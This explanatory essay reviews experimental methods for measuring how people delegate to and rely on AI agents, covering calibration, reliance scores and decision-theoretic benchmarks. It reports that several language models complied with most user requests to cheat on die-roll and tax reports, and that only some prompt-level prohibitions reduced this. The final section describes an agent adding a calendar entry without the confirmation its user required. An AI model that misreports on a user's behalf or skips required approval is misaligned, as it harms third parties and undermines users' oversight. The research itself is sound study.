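A participant who reads the vignette about Dana can say that the agent should ask before every payment, but she doesn't have to read forty prompts in a morning, and she loses no money if the agent pays a forger. Researchers who prefer behavioural experiments doubt that such answers predict what people do when prompts take up their time and mistakes cost them money.

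The case for observing what people delegate is strongest for the people who use the agent. If somebody connects the agent to a company's bank account and lets a bad $4,200 payment through, the company loses the money regardless of how she would have rated her trust in the agent on a seven-point scale. A developer who wants to know whether a new prompt protects customers has to measure what they delegate once the prompt is in place, because she can't learn that from an average trust score.

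People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people the option of having a machine do a slightly tedious reporting task for them, and about half delegated it. In two later studies by the same team, every participant tried the task both ways, and 74% then said they would rather do it themselves in future. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and different ways of instructing the machine. Still, a developer who saw only the 74% figure would probably have underestimated how many people delegate.

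Observation also picks up conduct that people are reluctant to admit. Few would say in a survey that they would have a machine misreport results for an extra 25 cents, but in one condition of the same experiments, about 85% of participants chose a setting that traded accuracy for profit.

### Four ways to observe a choice

| Design | What happens | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The participant answers, sees the agent's answer and gives a final answer | Both of her answers, the agent's answer, and whether she switched |
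| Delegation before any output | The participant does the task herself or lets the agent do it | Her choice, and often what she expected of the agent and of herself |
| Delegation by instruction | The participant tells the agent what to do, and the agent acts | The instruction, the result she wanted, and what the agent did |
| Supervision | The agent works while the participant watches and can stop it | When she stops it, and what it had done by then |

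Advice experiments measure reliance, and what they can show depends on when participants see the advice. Suppose Dana sees an invoice together with the agent's recommendation to pay it, and she pays. Researchers can't tell whether she followed the agent or would have paid anyway. If she records her own decision before seeing the recommendation, they can see whether the recommendation changed it.

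*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament for teams of people and AI agents, in which the human players agreed on an answer before seeing the agents' guesses. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players chose nitrogen, which was right. They then saw a guess from each of their two AI teammates, with a confidence score and an explanation. One agent proposed carbon with 93% confidence, and the other nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, and only this final answer counted.

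Asking people for their own answer before they see the agent's has drawbacks. They may defend an answer because they have already given it, and some would change their minds on a second look even without advice. A control group that reconsiders without seeing the agent's answer would show how often people change their minds anyway. The order also differs from an approval prompt, where Dana sees the agent's proposal before forming a view. To study that situation, researchers can show the recommendation immediately to one group and never to another, then compare their decisions. This measures the recommendation's average influence but doesn't identify which individuals it swayed.

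In the second design, participants choose before they see any output. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked participants before each question, "Do you want to answer this yourself, or let the AI answer for you?" Similarly, in an office, Dana might decide on Monday whether she or the agent will handle the week's invoices. The work doesn't exist yet, so she has to base her choice on what she expects.

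When people delegate by giving instructions, researchers can separate what the user asked for from what the agent did. If an agent files an inflated expense claim, the user may have asked it to, or the agent may have inflated an honest claim. Köbis and colleagues recorded people's instructions, asked them what they had wanted, and gave the same instructions to human and machine agents.

Supervision experiments let the agent work and record when people intervene. People can supervise an agent through approval prompts or with a switch that stops it. In the other half of the trivia tournament, a moderator read out a question clue by clue, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. Teams could "mute" an agent between questions, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. When one question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an agent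 interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

### Making the choice cost something

Payment gives participants a reason to care about the outcome of their choices. Suppose each correct answer pays 10 cents, whether the participant or the agent gives it. A participant who thinks she is right 80% of the time and the agent 60% expects 8 cents if she answers and 6 cents if she delegates. If she delegates anyway to save effort, she gives up 2 cents on average, whereas she would give up no money by ticking "I would let the agent do it" in response to a hypothetical question.

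The amounts at stake are usually small. Biswas and colleagues paid £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3 for 30 questions, so the bonus averaged at most 10 pence a question. When a participant thinks she and the AI are almost equally good, she loses only a fraction of a penny on average by choosing wrongly, so she may choose out of boredom or curiosity. Researchers learn more from questions where she thinks one is much better than the other.

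When each participant makes several choices, researchers often pay for only one, drawn at random afterwards. Köbis and colleagues did this in a study where each participant reported results themselves, instructed a machine and instructed another person. Because any of the three choices could determine their pay, participants had a reason to take each one seriously. They also couldn't behave well in one and make up the money in another.

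In the trivia tournaments, a correct interruption earned 10 points. A wrong one before the end of the question lost the team 5 points and shut the whole team out of that question and a follow-up worth up to 30 points. A careless agent could therefore do real damage to its team's score, which is possible in few of these experiments. The top three teams in each of the two tournaments won $150, $100 and $50, though Gor and colleagues write that the players came for the competition rather than the money.

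All of these payments are far smaller than the stakes at work. Someone who delegates a question worth 10 pence might not delegate a $4,200 payment, and participants in these studies could miss out on a bonus but never lost their own money. Studies with small payments are better evidence about what makes people delegate more or less than about how often they would delegate at work.

### Why researchers script the agent, and what it costs

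A live model's accuracy varies, which makes it hard to compare how people delegate to an AI that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. The model might get eight of ten answers right for one participant and five for the next, and it might answer the same question differently on two occasions. Biswas and colleagues therefore wrote the AI's answers in advance. Each participant saw an AI that was right on exactly 3 of 10 grammar questions, 6 of 10 travel-planning questions and 9 of 10 questions about pictures, with the errors in random positions. This kept the AI's accuracy on each task the same for every participant and let the researchers calculate what a perfectly logical observer would have believed after each answer.

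Scripting the AI's performance makes an experiment less realistic and its results harder to interpret. The grammar task asked whether a sentence was correct or incorrect, so guessing would have been right half the time. The AI was right only 30% of the time, and few offices would keep an assistant that did worse than guessing. The script also gave each task a single accuracy level, so if people delegated less in grammar, the reason could be the AI's errors or their confidence in their own grammar. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, whereas feedback at work can come late or not at all. Dana learned about the forged invoice three days later, and she may never find out that a client disliked the tone of an email the agent sent.

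Using a script may also deceive participants, depending on what the researchers tell them. If the researchers present prewritten answers as the live output of an AI, participants have consented to a different experiment from the one being run. Deception also creates a practical problem, because people who have learned to expect it may doubt that the payments are real, and payment then no longer gives them a reason to choose carefully. Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants for this reason.

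Köbis and colleagues avoided deception by building simple programs that carried out whatever participants chose. Gor and colleagues used real agents and told the players so, but had to accept 16 agents that differed in accuracy, confidence and style of explanation at once. Researchers can compromise by recording a real model's answers, selecting a set with the desired accuracy, and telling participants that they will see a selection of recorded answers. This is honest and keeps the errors realistic, although the researchers still choose the error rate.

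### How experience with one task affects the next

An office agent that drafts emails, books travel and pays invoices may be much better at one of these than another. Biswas and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI separately on each task. Their 240 participants each answered ten questions in each of three tasks, 7,200 in total, in random order. Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer the next question correctly and how confident they were in themselves. After every question, they saw the result and updated both ratings.

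Participants carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a participant's rating of the AI at the end of one task predicted a rating about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Part of this correlation could arise because some people give high ratings to everything. The better evidence is that the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief, which rating habits can't explain because task order was random. Accuracy had no further effect once the analysis included what participants believed, which suggests that it affected their next starting belief by shaping their impressions of the AI.

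The researchers treat it as rational for users to reset their impression of the AI completely for each new task, but this seems too strict. All three tasks used the same AI, so a user who has seen it do one task well has some reason to expect it to do better at another. Although users did carry their impressions from one task to another, the experiment doesn't show that they did so too much.

Within a task, people learned slowly. To measure this, the researchers asked each participant in advance what she would believe after one more correct answer and after one more mistake. These replies show how firmly she held her starting belief, which the researchers express as a number n₀, as if she had already seen n₀ answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the change in belief after answer number t:

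change = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake. Suppose a participant starts at 70% and her replies imply n₀ = 10. If the first answer is wrong, her belief should fall by 6.4 percentage points, because (0 − 0.7) / 11 ≈ −0.064. On average, participants' beliefs moved about half as far as the Bayesian formula gives (0.52 of the Bayesian step in the main analysis and 0.47 to 0.49 in the others).

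The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. People find it hard to answer questions about their own future beliefs, and only 3,430 updates passed the strictest quality checks. Random errors in those answers make the calculated steps less accurate, which alone would pull the estimate below 1.

Both beliefs about the AI and self-confidence predicted delegation. In a model with both, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. For someone on the fence, that means moving from 50% to about 55%, or down to about 46%. (Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence didn't predict delegation once they controlled for beliefs, but their own regression shows that it did.)

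Together, the results give a rough idea of how much good work on one task makes people more likely to delegate another. Suppose one user finishes the email task rating the agent 30 points higher than another user does. She would start the payment task rating it about 9 points higher, which would raise her chance of delegating the first payment from 50% to about 54%. The effect is modest, but it would occur before she had seen the agent make any payments, and some of it would persist because users update slowly.

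### What people ask a machine to do

Delegation can also change what people are willing to have done in their name. Köbis and colleagues studied this with a die-roll task that researchers often use to measure cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each one, and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

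The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine that they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reports | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Specified the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picked one of three datasets: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
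| A machine that pursues a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. Among those who did, honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study, so the pattern doesn't depend on forcing people to use the machine.

The researchers' explanation is that people want the money but don't want to see themselves as liars. Turning a dial toward profit lets them leave the method to the machine, without spelling out a lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". An office user might likewise be unwilling to type "add 40 miles to my travel claim" but willing to type "get me the best refund you can".

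Part of the gap might come from how the study counted honesty. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, compared with one of the three datasets, so people who set the dial at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reports instead, so they don't depend on counting a setting one notch from accurate as cheating. That check can't rule out careless dial-turning, but carelessness wouldn't explain why half of participants, rather than a third, picked the accurate dataset.

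In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a machine and once for another person. By their own account, they asked for cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no significant difference between those for machines and those for people. In a similar study about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare slightly less than human agents (82.9% of income against 85.0%).

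The agents' behavior differed much more than the requests did. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across both tasks, even though the researchers paid them to do what the writer of the instructions wanted. Machine agents complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

The team then tested whether a written message could stop the models from misreporting die rolls. They tried a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or at the end of the user's instruction.

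In the die-roll task without any message, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with any of the six combinations of message and position. The other three became mostly honest only when the user's instruction ended with the prohibition. Messages worked somewhat better in the tax task, where those at the end of the instruction were generally effective on every model except Llama.

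The message that worked best is awkward to use in practice, because a developer would have to write a separate prohibition for each kind of dishonesty and attach it to the instruction of a user who may want to cheat. The models tested also date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones. The finding about people may hold for longer, because it concerns how an interface lets them phrase a request. It suggests a safety measure that doesn't depend on the model, which is to make users state what the agent should report rather than what it should achieve.

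### Distrust, or a wish to decide?

People often keep decisions that an algorithm would make better, and many researchers have attributed this to distrust of algorithms. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested that explanation with two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants' payments depended on their decisions. Each participant stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants underused both agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that the reluctance to delegate may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

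The first half of that conclusion is well supported. If a special distrust of AI were the main obstacle, people should have preferred the human agent, but they didn't. The comparison was within each person, so differences between groups can't easily explain this result.

The second half needs more evidence, because a wish to decide is only one reason to turn down both agents. Participants may also have overestimated their own ability. Someone who hears that the agent beats most people, but believes she does too, will keep the decision simply to earn more. She may also enjoy the task, or expect to regret an agent's mistake more than her own. Self-confidence reduced delegation in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, although the agent was an AI and participants had no human alternative.

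Researchers could separate these motives by paying participants for correct decisions and measuring how much extra money they need before they delegate. Suppose a correct decision pays $1, and a participant believes that the agent is right 90% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. By her estimates, delegating earns her 10 cents more on average. If she refuses until she is offered another 5 cents, she values deciding for herself at 15 cents. If she delegates as soon as her estimates favour the agent, she has no such preference, and her earlier refusals came from what she believed about herself or the agent.

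There is independent evidence that some people value choosing for its own sake. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp measured this preference apart from any practical benefit of choosing and found it in a majority of participants. A substantial minority preferred not to choose, so an average across both groups would be a poor guide to any one user.

Other results show that people readily give up control in some tasks. *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises an experiment by a team including Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer in which people chose between lotteries. Most delegated from the start to an algorithm that picked the option with the highest average payoff, while clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict what they would have chosen. A general desire for control should have discouraged people from delegating to either. About half of Köbis and colleagues'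 participants also delegated the die-roll task when they had the option. Consistent with this, Gabi Schaap of Radboud University found from stated choices that the trade-off between control and benefits depends on the context.

Together, the experiments suggest that wanting to make decisions themselves is one of several reasons people don't delegate, and that it is stronger in some people and for some tasks. They also count against distrust of AI as a general explanation. A user who refuses to let the office agent handle payments may therefore not change her mind when the developer publishes better accuracy figures. She might hand them over if she could keep the decisions she cares about, such as which supplier to pay first when money is short.

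### Experts playing with real agents

Most of these experiments use tasks that participants have no special skill in, but the trivia tournament had 23 experienced players. It also had 16 AI agents that other people had built for an open competition. Over 24 matches, Gor and colleagues recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an answer that the team had seen. Few experiments observe both kinds of decision in the same people.

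Before each round, teams picked their agents from a shared pool. They knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to learn from experience which ones were good. When they decided whether to mute an agent, its recent accuracy mattered most. Most teams gained points by muting, but they tended to do it only after the agent had lost them points. The gain is partly an estimate, because nobody can know whether a human player would have answered correctly if the agent had stayed silent.

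Teams did well with the answers they could see. People and agents together outperformed either alone. Teams failed to use a correct AI suggestion in only 3.7% of opportunities and let a wrong one mislead them in only 1.5%, though an earlier preprint gives slightly higher figures. When people and AI disagreed, the agents' confidence scores were almost useless for telling who was right.

Under-reliance rose to 60.7% when a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two agents agreed with it. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a team without that bias might have done the same, because an answer that two parties reach separately is usually more likely to be right. There are many possible wrong answers, and both would have to choose the same one. Agreement was a less reliable guide than usual in this tournament,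 because the question writers had set out to make the questions difficult for both people and AI.

The tournament also can't show what caused people to rely on an agent. Teams chose their own agents, and a more confident agent may also have given better explanations or got easier questions. The 387 delegation decisions came from only nine teams, so one cautious team could shift the average noticeably. A follow-up could keep the real agents and the prizes but assign agents to teams at random and change the confidence score on a random half of the answers. The researchers would have to warn players that some scores had been altered, and the warning might make players pay less attention to all the scores.

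## The case for scoring choices against the best possible ones

Suppose the developer of the office agent rewrites its approval prompts in a warmer, more confident tone. Dana's trust rating rises from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7, and she now approves 97 of every 100 payments instead of 93. Judged only by the questionnaire and click log, the new prompts look like a success, but her decisions have become worse. Five of every 100 payments are forgeries. With the old prompts, Dana denied four forgeries and three genuine payments, so she made four wrong decisions. With the new ones, she denies one forgery and two genuine payments, so she makes six wrong decisions, four of which send money to a forger.

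Researchers who score choices against the best possible ones still collect ratings and clicks, but they judge them good or bad only after comparing them with what the agent got right.

### What a claim about calibration needs

To measure calibration, researchers need figures for both the person's trust and the agent's reliability. The simplest measure is a subtraction:

calibration gap = believed accuracy − actual accuracy

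If Dana expects the agent to get 99 of 100 payments right and it gets 90 right, the gap is +9 points, which is overtrust. A negative gap is distrust. Both numbers must be in the same units, so researchers can't use a rating such as 5 out of 7 and have to ask something like "How many of the agent's next 100 payments will be right?"

A study in which the agent always fails can't support a claim about calibration. Suppose participants read only about forged invoices that the agent paid, and a warning lowers their estimate of the agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%. The new estimate is better if the agent gets 60% of payments right, but worse if it gets 95% right. To find out whether a warning improves calibration, researchers need at least two agents that differ in reliability.

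| Believed accuracy | Agent that is right 95% of the time | Agent that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 75% |
| Warning A | 60% | 55% |
| Warning B | 80% | 60% |

Warning A lowers trust in both agents by the same amount, so people still see a difference of only 5 points between agents that are really 35 points apart. Warning B widens the difference to 20 points by lowering trust only in the agent that deserves less. Benk and Sokol state the requirement causally, saying that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

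An average can also hide large gaps. Suppose the agent gets 98% of 900 payments to known suppliers right, but only 60% of 100 payments to new ones. It is right on 942 of the 1,000. If Dana expects 94% on every payment, she is almost perfectly calibrated overall but 34 points too trusting with new suppliers, where forgery is most likely. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a chosen way of grouping the cases.

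### Scoring the disagreements

Researchers can also leave beliefs aside and score decisions. A common method is to count how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this counts agreement as reliance, even when the person would have given the same answer alone. They therefore have people answer first, and score only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

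relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to the AI's right answer / cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her right answer / cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

A person with perfect judgment scores 100% on both measures, because she always switches when the advice is good and never when it is bad. But always switching also gives 100% on the first measure, and never switching gives 100% on the second, so neither score means much alone. Someone who switches at random, however often, gets two scores that add up to about 100%. Only a higher total shows that she can tell good advice from bad.

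Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews and could change each answer after seeing the AI's verdict. A random half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the verdict. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, so that there would be enough wrong advice to study. Participants earned 12 cents for each right answer.

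| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Without highlighted words, people switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They rarely changed their minds, and the quality of the advice made almost no difference. This suggests they could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers read the 71.9% of cases in which people did not follow it as a sign that they could.

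With highlighted words they did somewhat better, switching 38.9% of the time to right answers and 30.5% to wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people didn't simply follow the AI more, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the data are compatible with a fall of about 10 points and the rise in relative AI reliance was itself borderline (p = .05). The change in accuracy from first to final answer differed significantly between the groups (p = .02), but neither group became significantly more accurate than it had been without advice.

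The trust ratings barely differed, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on behaviour. People who gave higher ratings switched to correct advice more often, but were less likely to stick with their own answer when the advice was wrong. The researchers asked about trust only afterwards, so it may not have caused these differences. If it did, a developer who simply raised trust would lead people to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

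Other studies show why it helps to report the two scores separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but they lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a pooled score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

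### One hundred invoices

Suppose Dana makes an initial decision about whether to pay each of 100 invoices, sees the agent's recommendation, and then makes a final decision. The developer then adds a display of the agent's confidence, and Dana judges another 100 invoices with the same mix. When she and the agent agree, she keeps her answer.

| Who was right at first | Invoices | Final decisions right, no display | Final decisions right, with display |
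|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only the agent | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Only Dana | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 68 |

The display raised her relative self-reliance from 40% to 70%, so she got six more invoices right. It also lowered her relative AI reliance from 70% to 60%, so she got four more wrong. Overall, she followed the agent less often but got two more invoices right. A developer who tracked only how often she accepted its advice would have judged the display a failure.

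Alone, Dana would get 50 invoices right and the agent 70. To beat the agent, she has to gain more by overruling its wrong advice than she loses by overruling its right advice. Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as:

relative self-reliance × cases where only she is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI is right

With the display, Dana overrules the agent correctly on 0.7 × 20 = 14 invoices and wrongly on 0.4 × 40 = 16, so the team gets two fewer invoices right than the agent would alone. Without the display, the figures were 8 and 12. She now overrules the agent 30 times rather than 20 and is right 47% of the time rather than 40%, but she needs to be right more than half the time for the team to beat the agent.

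Signal detection theory separates two things that these scores mix: how well a person can tell good cases from bad, and how ready she is to say yes. For an approval prompt, let H be the share of good actions that the user approves and F the share of bad actions that she approves. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who approves good and bad actions equally often, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is negative when she leans toward approving and positive when she leans toward denying.

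Suppose that in the morning Dana approves 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. By late afternoon she approves 98% and 50%, for a d′ of 2.05 and a c of −1.03. She can still recognise a bad action about as well as before, but she has become much readier to click "allow". Training her to spot forgeries would address the wrong problem. (If she approved every bad action in the study, z would be infinite, so researchers need a fair number of bad actions and usually apply a small correction.)

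The same formulas work for the 60 invoices on which Dana and the agent disagree, with "follow the agent" in place of "approve". Without the display she follows 70% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so d′ is 0.27 and c is −0.39. With it she follows 60% and 30%, so d′ is 0.78 and c is +0.14. The display makes her much better at telling good advice from bad, but also more reluctant to follow any of it. That reluctance lowers her accuracy, because the agent is right in two of every three disagreements.

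When both kinds of mistake cost the same, and with the theory's usual bell-curve assumptions, the best criterion is:

best c = ln(cases of wrong advice / cases of right advice) / d′ = ln(20/40) / 0.78 = −0.89

At that setting Dana would follow about 90% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice, and would get about 72 invoices right. Without the display, her best option was to follow the agent almost every time, which would have got 70 right. So the display gave her enough information to beat the agent, but she lost that advantage by becoming too cautious.

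### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Scoring a person's choices by their outcomes can be unfair. If a forgery is flawless and the agent has handled that supplier correctly for years, approving the payment is sensible, but relative self-reliance may still count it as a failure because it turns out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it.

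In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the second idea into a calculation. They start from a contradiction in the usual definition. Without the display, Dana followed 60% of wrong advice but rejected only 30% of right advice, which looks like over-reliance. Yet following the agent every time would have raised her score from 66 to 70, which suggests she relied on it too little.

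They solve this by imagining a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation. She knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. For the invoices, this gives four scores.

| Score | How it is worked out | No display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the agent and never following it | 70 | 70 |
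| Benchmark | The rational decision-maker | 90 | 90 |
| Benchmark at Dana's rate | The rational decision-maker, if she has to follow the agent as often as Dana does | 90 | 80 |
| Actual score | Dana | 66 | 68 |

For now, the benchmark assumes that the rational decision-maker can always tell who is right and therefore loses only the ten invoices that Dana and the agent both get wrong. Without the display, Dana follows the agent in 40 of the 60 disagreements (28 times rightly and 12 wrongly), which matches the number in which the agent is right. With the display, she follows the agent in only 30. Even someone who chose those 30 perfectly would miss ten cases where the agent was right, so the third score falls to 80.

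Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall in two:

reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at her rate) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (benchmark at her rate − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the agent too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the two add up to more than 1, the team scores below the baseline. Without the display, Dana's reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 1.2. The display halves her discrimination loss to 0.6 but raises her reliance loss to 0.5.

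These results depend on how much the rational decision-maker could know. Suppose the only clue is the confidence display, which shows "high" in 40 disagreements, of which the agent is right in 32, and "low" in the other 20, of which it is right in 8. The best rule is to follow the agent only when the display shows "high", which gets 30 + 32 + 12 = 74 invoices right rather than 90. Someone who follows it in only 30 of the "high" cases can expect to get 68 right, which is Dana's score. Against this benchmark she has no discrimination loss, and her whole shortfall comes from following the agent too rarely. Guo and colleagues address this by calculating an upper bound, which treats every case as if its outcome were knowable, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together.

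The reanalysis covered three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than was best, which Bansal and colleagues suspected was why explanations hadn't helped. In the reanalysis, this over-reliance accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would have helped little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker barely improved on it, so no team could have gained much, with or without explanations. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

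The framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover a user who changes the amount of a payment instead of allowing or denying it. It also doesn't show whether a person misjudges the AI or herself. A benchmark can also leave out things the person knows. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system that assigns each case to a person or an AI has to identify where each is better, and that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. If Dana phoned the supplier, a benchmark calculated from the agent's log might count her well-founded refusal as under-reliance.

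### Lost rewards and double counting

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, reduce the comparison to one number, the trust calibration distance:

T = total reward from the best decisions − total reward from the team's decisions

If every right decision earns one point, Dana's distance is 34 without the display and 32 with it, and perfect calibration would be 0. The measure is easy to compute and can give a $4,200 forgery more weight than a delayed reply. But it grows with the number of decisions, and it doesn't show whether she relied too much or too little. It also penalizes her for the ten invoices that she and the agent both got wrong, although she had little reason to doubt an answer they had both reached.

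Henrique and Santos also built an algorithm that learns when to trust each team member's opinion. On data from earlier studies, the decisions it recommended would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the participants' own. These gains come from replacing people's recorded decisions with the algorithm's, so they don't show that people would take its advice.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for combining advice badly: giving the AI's evidence too little or too much weight, and counting the same evidence twice.

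Suppose forged and genuine invoices are equally common, and Dana must decide whether to pay one. Its letterhead is four times as likely to appear on a genuine invoice as on a forged one, but its unfamiliar account number is eight times as likely to appear on a forged one. The odds that the invoice is genuine are then 4 to 8, so Dana should reject it. The agent has looked only at the letterhead and recommends payment. Its recommendation adds no information because Dana has already counted the letterhead. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies by four again, gets odds of 16 to 8, and pays an invoice that is probably forged.

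In the model, trust is a weight β on the agent's evidence. A person who ignores the overlap decides by:

log odds = her own evidence + β × the agent's evidence

With full trust (β = 1), Dana pays the invoice. With β = 0.25, she multiplies the odds by only 4^0.25 ≈ 1.4, which makes them about 5.7 to 8. She therefore rejects the invoice, and her mistaken distrust protects her from another mistake.

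Kong and colleagues show that a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than she would be alone when:

share of the AI's clues that she already has > 1 − β/2

At full trust, this happens when more than half of the clues overlap. At 90% overlap, an AI makes her decisions worse unless its evidence is at least 80% as strong as hers. At half trust, that threshold falls to 60%. But distrust also makes her ignore good advice from a strong AI. Giving the AI's evidence its full weight therefore doesn't always produce the most accurate decisions.

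The test of the model used data from people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI help. Teams using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone, while teams using Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone. People gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight that would be rational under the model.

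That figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at the same question, a record participants couldn't see. A simulated rule that combined this accuracy with people's stated confidence raised the GPT-4o team's accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

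The experiment provides little evidence about double counting, because only about 7% of GPT-4o's clues and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what people already knew. At the measured level of trust, even ignoring the overlap completely would harm someone only if the overlap exceeded 86%. A proper test would need people and an AI working from nearly the same evidence, as Dana and the agent do when both look at the same invoice.

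### Measuring decisions is not measuring trust

Benk and Sokol object that researchers measure calibration and appropriate reliance in the same way although the concepts differ. Their objection also applies to the newer measures. Henrique and Santos acknowledge using reliance as a proxy for trust, and Kong and colleagues infer trust from how much weight people give advice.

Calibrated trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. A user who knows that the agent gets only 90% of payments right may still approve everything because she has no time to check. Another may wrongly believe that it gets 99% right but still decide well, because a company rule makes her phone every new supplier before paying.

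A developer who only wants to know whether the company loses money can look at users' decisions alone. To choose a remedy, the developer also needs to know how accurate users believe the agent is. Publishing the agent's true accuracy could correct the belief of a user who overtrusts it, but a busy user who already knows the accuracy would learn nothing new. A study of a safety measure can record both decisions and beliefs by asking users how accurate they think the agent is before some of the scored decisions.

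### When an action is unwanted but not wrong

All these scores need a best choice, and some decisions don't have an obvious one. In Oh and colleagues' language-class log, the agent added a harmless review session to the user's calendar without the confirmation she had required. Keeping the session is the right decision if researchers score only whether the calendar entry is correct, but not if they score whether the agent followed her instruction.

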